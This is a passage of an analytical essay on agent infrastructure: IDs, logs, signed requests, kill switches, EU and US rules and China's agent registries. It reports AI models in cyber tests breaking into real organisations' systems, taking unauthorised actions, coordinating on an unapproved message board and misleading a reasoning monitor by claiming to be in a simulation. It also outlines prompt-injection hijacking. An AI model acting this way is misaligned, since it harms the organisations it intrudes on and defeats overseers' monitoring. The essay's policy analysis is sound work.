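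OpenAI held the other half of the evidence. Its security team had noticed unusual activity by the models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. The two companies' first accounts differed on how the intrusion began. Hugging Face later published a 23-page report to which OpenAI contributed (Fortune, 2026). In August, METR, which evaluates AI models, published an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that several agents had coordinated over several days on an unapproved message board. Closing an official agent channel would not stop agents from using a board like that.

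OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which is the kind of learning incident reports are meant to produce. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In three cases, models that were supposed to attack simulated targets had entered the systems of real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found the cases the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

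The search also overlooked transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found it in August and reported it in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. After finding the case, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. No other case was as serious.

For months, Anthropic and its testing partner held records containing evidence of these break-ins but had not properly checked them. Anthropic concedes that monitoring the tests in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. But if the company had deleted the logs after 30 days, its default for customer data, the January case would probably never have been discovered.

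In Anthropic's tests on the three main cases, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. This led the monitor to classify the case as causing no real harm. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it largely accepted the models' stated beliefs. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when given stronger hints that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. This supports the advice of Ezell and colleagues to keep enough information to re-create an incident, since the written reasoning alone would have misled investigators.

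An agent channel would have helped little here, because the models reached their targets over the ordinary internet. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four cases, but some tests require internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

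Outsiders have since gained a better view, but only because the companies agreed to it. Anthropic's agreement with the evaluator METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October the company went further and gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees. These arrangements do not give any access to the organisations that the models broke into.

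### Surveillance of users

If an agent reads its user's email, shops for them and books their medical appointments, its log records much of the user's private life. Chan and colleagues accept this privacy objection to logging. They add that agents may be easier to monitor than people because everything an agent does passes through one deployer, and that governments or deployers could abuse this.

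Their main remedy is to limit how many records each party can see and how detailed those records are. A regulator needs only totals to find out how many agents trade shares. Police investigating a scam may need one user's full log, and an independent third party could first decide whether they have a good enough reason. As a precedent, the US futures regulator collects identifying information about traders above a certain size.

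Removing names from logs is a weaker protection than deleting the data early or not collecting it. Sidhu and colleagues point to research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. But harms that develop slowly are harder to find without the data.

The privacy objection is strongest against long-term logs of people's private agents. It is weaker against live monitoring that stores nothing, although software still reads everything the agent does. It hardly applies to a company's own tests. The transcripts that revealed the 2026 incidents recorded models attempting exercises, so keeping them for years would have little or no effect on users' privacy. A requirement to keep and check logs could reasonably start with such tests.

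### Nobody to sue

In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) object that visibility gives a victim no remedy, because someone can watch an anonymous agent closely and "still have no defendant". They say the same of reputation systems and measures that prevent harm, since none of these identifies a person or company that a court can hold responsible. Some of the authors work for state bodies behind a Chinese identity system for agents, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But Hugging Face did face this problem for at least five days, when it had thousands of recorded events but could not name anyone responsible.

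Chan's definition of visibility includes who uses an agent, and the paper suggests that IDs could name the user and the deployer, so He and colleagues are a little unfair in presenting his approach as a matter of watching agents. But Chan does treat naming a responsible person as optional, and a victim who wants compensation needs that name.

A name is also not enough to support a legal claim. He and colleagues themselves say that a claim needs two links, one from the harmful action to the agent and one from the agent to a person or company. Identity binding supplies only the second. The first requires a reliable record of what the agent did, such as a log or a signature on each request. The named person may also be a front for whoever was in charge. The organisations that Anthropic notified had the opposite problem to Hugging Face's. They knew which company was responsible, but that company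 held much of the evidence.

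## Who builds the infrastructure and who can require it

Somebody has to pay for IDs, logs and agent channels, and the benefit often goes to someone else. When Filan asked which measures he was keenest on, Chan said he was confused about what to prioritise and offered two tests. The first is whether the measure is an easy win that existing efforts or laws could bring about. The second is whether society can scale it up or down as evidence about agents comes in.

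Agent IDs do well on both. There is already broad agreement that companies should be open about where they use AI, and Chan thought it plausible that legislators would accept IDs. An ID can also start as a bare identifier and later include a user's name, but removing the name is probably harder than adding it. Chan and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper on IDs that once IDs exist, people may press for more information in them. A regulator could drop the user's name from the format, but by then websites might rely on names to decide whom to serve, and nobody could recall the copies already made.

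A kill switch tied to IDs may fail the second test, because a government might not give it up even if agents turned out to be harmless. Chan spoke of "a point of no return". Yet earlier in the interview he listed an "off switch" for worms as an example of agent infrastructure. The two differ mainly in who can use the switch, on which agents and for how long. In his later GovAI essay, Chan describes "circuit breakers" that avoid most of the problem. A stock exchange, for instance, could temporarily stop agents from trading on its own market without being able to stop their other activities.

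### What the EU AI Act requires

Chan cited the EU AI Act as evidence that IDs were an easy win. Speaking from memory, he told Filan that Article 50 "or something" requires providers of general-purpose AI systems to ensure that people know when they are dealing with one. He took this to mean some sort of identification.

He had the right article, but it requires less than an ID. Article 50(1) covers any AI system intended to interact directly with people, whether or not it is general-purpose. The provider must design the system so that those people learn they are interacting with AI. This duty doesn't apply when that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and some systems used against crime are exempt. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty applies from 2 August 2026.

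A chatbot that introduces itself as an AI assistant seems to comply with Article 50(1) even without an identifier, but its user still couldn't tell the deployer which instance caused a problem. The duty also covers only interactions with natural persons. An agent that buys a ticket on an airline's website may deal only with the airline's software, and Article 50(1) doesn't require it to identify itself to software.

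Chan and colleagues had pointed out this gap five months before the interview. Someone who knows they are dealing with an AI system may not know which one it is, or that it is unusually vulnerable to attack. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues says only that identifiers "could be a part of" existing duties to inform people. That is a fair reading, since a company could use an ID to comply, but requiring IDs would take a new rule.

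### Who could demand an ID

According to the 2024 paper, governments, services and counterparties would want IDs and could press for them. Governments already require identity checks for some financial transactions, and they could make banks obtain an ID from any agent that moves a large sum. Services such as telephone companies want to reduce abuse. Counterparties want to avoid hijacked agents, and a large company could pressure everyone else by refusing to deal with agents without IDs.

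Chan and colleagues also count messaging and crowdwork platforms among the services that could require IDs, because an agent that can persuade or hire people can have effects it couldn't have alone.

A service could offer a plugin that connects agents to it and works only with an ID. In 2024 this looked attractive because agents struggled with ordinary web pages. But anyone could write a rival plugin that didn't require an ID, so the service would have to restrict access directly. For example, it could allow visitors without an ID enough requests for a person but too few for most agents.

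CAPTCHAs, the puzzles and background checks that websites use to detect bots, could also enforce the rule. A visitor that failed would have to show an ID or accept restrictions, and an agent that showed one could skip the test. According to the 2025 paper, many services also deal with ordinary programs, which have no IDs and are unlikely to get them, so CAPTCHAs would have to distinguish agents from other bots as well as from people.

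Chan suggests that anti-bot companies could confuse agents with irrelevant content, or alter a page in ways that people can't see. These tricks exploit weaknesses that attackers can also use to hijack agents, so AI developers have good reason to fix them. Fixing them may also make agents harder to detect.

A site that can't detect agents could instead ask everyone for credentials. Chan imagines Yelp or Trustpilot demanding proof of a real-world identity, or at least a social media account, for every review. This would catch agents that pass for people, but reviewers who have never used an agent would also lose some of their anonymity.

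Even a universal ID requirement would achieve little if nobody acted on the IDs, and people often ignore signs that a website is untrustworthy. Software could decide for them, as browsers do when they reject an invalid HTTPS certificate. But browsers have a simple test to apply, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear what information would justify refusing to interact with an agent.

### What companies will build on their own

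In the GovAI essay, Chan expects commercial incentives to drive most of this work. To attract users, developers will want to offer limited permissions, previews of actions and ways to undo them. They also want agents to work with websites and each other. Google, for example, has already released a protocol for communication between agents.

Companies' interests can still differ from those of users. A developer could set the default spending limit too high or hide the undo function for certain actions. Chan compares this with credit cards, where regulation made it easier for customers to dispute fraudulent charges.

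Checking official IDs is the only gap that Chan thinks clearly requires government involvement. Suppose a company's agent shows a supplier a government-issued ID for the business. A contractor can build the software, but the supplier also needs access to a government system, such as a public key, to confirm that the ID is genuine. Providing that access would cost relatively little in countries that already have digital IDs.

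Chan also sees a stronger case for government involvement in managing systemic risks. If several companies use the same AI company's agent to manage their inventory, an attacker could plant one prompt injection on a supplier's website and hijack all of their agents. To spot this early, someone would have to combine data from competing businesses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged some information-sharing between AI companies, but competition may keep them from sharing enough.

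In Chan's examples from finance, the United States acted only after a crisis: it created its Financial Stability Oversight Council after the crisis of 2008, and its securities regulator standardised circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. He still recommends that governments mostly monitor for now, and bring companies together or regulate if private infrastructure fails. Governments that follow this advice could again act only after a disaster. The Hugging Face break-in in 2026, when the victim had no standard way to tell whose agent was attacking, seems like a reason to reconsider it.

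He has three further doubts about infrastructure that companies build:

- **Security:** Companies may underinvest because customers pay little attention to it until a failure makes the news. But large technology companies have reputations to protect.
- **Neutrality:** An anti-bot service could secretly exempt some agents, or a website could let a favoured company's agent make more requests.
- **Interoperability:** An ID might work only with agents from one platform, much as a business can't move its Google Maps profile to Yelp.

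Chan wrote that there was no evidence yet of interoperability problems, and that it was unclear whether favouritism would arise. The 2025 paper gives these risks somewhat more weight, because a dominant company can gain from incompatibility if it shuts out competitors. Governments could build the infrastructure instead, but officials may lack the technical skill, and people may avoid a state system because they fear surveillance or censorship.

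### HTTPS and BGP

The spread of HTTPS is a hopeful precedent for leaving this infrastructure to companies. No central authority enforced it. According to Chan and colleagues, it became the norm because people came to understand its benefits and because browsers, search engines and other organisations promoted it. Chan adds that faster processors reduced the overhead of encryption.

The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) is a cautionary example for agent infrastructure. Networks use it to tell each other which parts of the internet they can reach, but the original protocol cannot check these claims. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally sent out routing information that took the site down worldwide. Chan and colleagues note that networks have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version. A network that leaves a common protocol can lose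 traffic, and it may not benefit until enough others have switched too.

A website that adopted HTTPS benefited immediately because its visitors stopped seeing warnings. A few browser makers could also pressure millions of sites. Agent IDs could spread the same way if the main anti-bot services and websites treated agents without IDs noticeably worse. Without that pressure, IDs look more like secure BGP, since an ID is of little use until other parties recognise it.

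### Signed requests and NIST's project

Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare uses to recognise agents, is a partial test of Chan's argument. An agent's operator publishes a public key, and the agent signs each web request with the matching private key. The website can then confirm which operator the request came from. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests using the same underlying standard, although no general law requires it to.

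This gives some support to Chan's view that companies will build such infrastructure for their own reasons. But no other product in the 2025 AI Agent Index signed its requests, so apparently most developers weren't yet losing enough from unsigned requests to start signing them.

A signature of this kind also identifies less than the ID in Chan's papers. It can show that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but not necessarily which user or instance sent it. If company-level signatures become the norm, the BGP case suggests that adding instance-level identification later could be slow.

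The US government has so far stayed close to the role that Chan recommends. In February 2026 the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the US standards agency NIST, published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to agents. The paper mainly covers how organisations that want to use agents securely should identify them and authorise what they do. According to NCCoE's page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI), by mid-November the centre had published a summary of the comments it received and opened an online resource hub. NCCoE was still collecting comments on a "potential" project and had not announced whether it would build a demonstration.

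### China's standards and registries

China has moved faster, led by state bodies. In June 2026 it released seven national standards for connecting agents. Li (2026), in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*, describes them as a unified framework for how agents identify themselves, find one another, work together and use outside tools. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports that they aim to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents. Chan expects companies to pursue much the same benefits without a government's help.

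Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) makes clear that the standards are guidance, so they don't by themselves require anyone to register an agent. One of them defines an identity code meant to be traceable and unique to each agent. By late July the organisers had issued just over 2,000 codes to agents in key industries. For comparison, the social network Moltbook alone had more than 1.5 million agents. China has published the standards in English and plans Russian and Arabic versions.

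The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, has developed a separate network that registers agents, verifies their identities and helps them find each other. Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reports that a centre in Xiamen began trial operation on 18 September, following one in Beijing. Six applications joined at the launch, and the first in commercial use traces the origin of goods traded with the BRICS countries. By early October the network had opened to outside users, according to Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.

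A CAICT official told Xiamen Daily that the network would also strengthen China's ability to make rules and secure basic internet resources for the AI era. Chan's essay focuses on where companies will fail to meet a need, so it leaves out this motive. A government may want to build agent infrastructure even where companies would do it well, because whoever builds it can influence the rules.

### An identity split between two agencies

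The most ambitious Chinese plan is a national identity layer that would connect agents to real people without telling websites who those people are. He and colleagues describe how it works for an individual:

1. The person proves their identity once, with a face check, to an online service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
2. The ministry's service gives the State Information Center (SIC), a body under the national planning agency, a reference number for the person but no name. Any other organisation would receive a different number.
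3. SIC links the number to the agent's public key and issues a credential saying that a verified person is behind the agent.
4. The agent uses the credential to prove this to any service that asks, and the service keeps a record.

To find the person, a legal authority must first make SIC hand over the reference number and then make the ministry match it to a name.

| Party | Person's name | Reference number | Agent |
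|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Knows | Knows | Doesn't know |
| State Information Center | Doesn't know | Knows | Knows |
| Website or other service | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Knows |
| Legal authority that compels both agencies | Knows | Knows | Knows |

This design protects people well against intrusive websites and against a leak from either agency, but much less against the state, which can compel both agencies. No technical barrier stops an improper request, and the system does not notify the person affected. Each agency may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to check a complete trace. He and his colleagues concede all this and say the design is defensible only where courts or other institutions credibly constrain the authorities. They decline to judge whether China meets that condition.

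The layer is also less precise than the IDs in Chan's papers. Sub-agents that use their parent's connection to the system share its key, so a signature can't show which of them acted. Because the face check happens only once, a person who sells their identity could attach their name to any number of agents.

The plan includes a version of the kill switch. SIC can revoke credentials, after which any service that requires proof will reject the agents on their next request. This is weaker than the switch Chan worried about, because the agents keep running and can still use services that don't require proof. Important open questions include which agencies may request a revocation and how a person could appeal. SIC can technically act alone, although its procedures forbid it.

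Hiding people's names from companies makes the registry's power to cut off their agents more necessary. A website that never learns who is behind an agent can't ban a person who returns with a new one, but the registry can cut off all of that person's agents. The privacy protection therefore gives the state more control over who can take part.

Registration is voluntary under current law, so in principle the system can be scaled up or down, as Chan's test requires. But the pressure to register will grow as more services require proof of it. Chan and his colleagues say they don't know whether a future law will make registration compulsory.

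They are also insiders. The lead author, Yifan He, is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that runs it. The coauthors work for the state bodies involved. Outsiders can't inspect or reproduce the system, so the admissions of weakness deserve more trust than the claims about how well it works.

The paper scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether the launch happened, because there appears to be no public report of it and the Xiamen trial seems to belong to CAICT's separate network.

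Even after a successful launch, agents that act across borders would remain a problem. Chan and his colleagues predict that countries with strong legal protections will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that the agent economy will split between the two groups. If an agent registered in China cheated a European shop, the shop would need the Chinese authorities to find the agent's owner, and countries have not yet agreed to recognise each other's agent identities.
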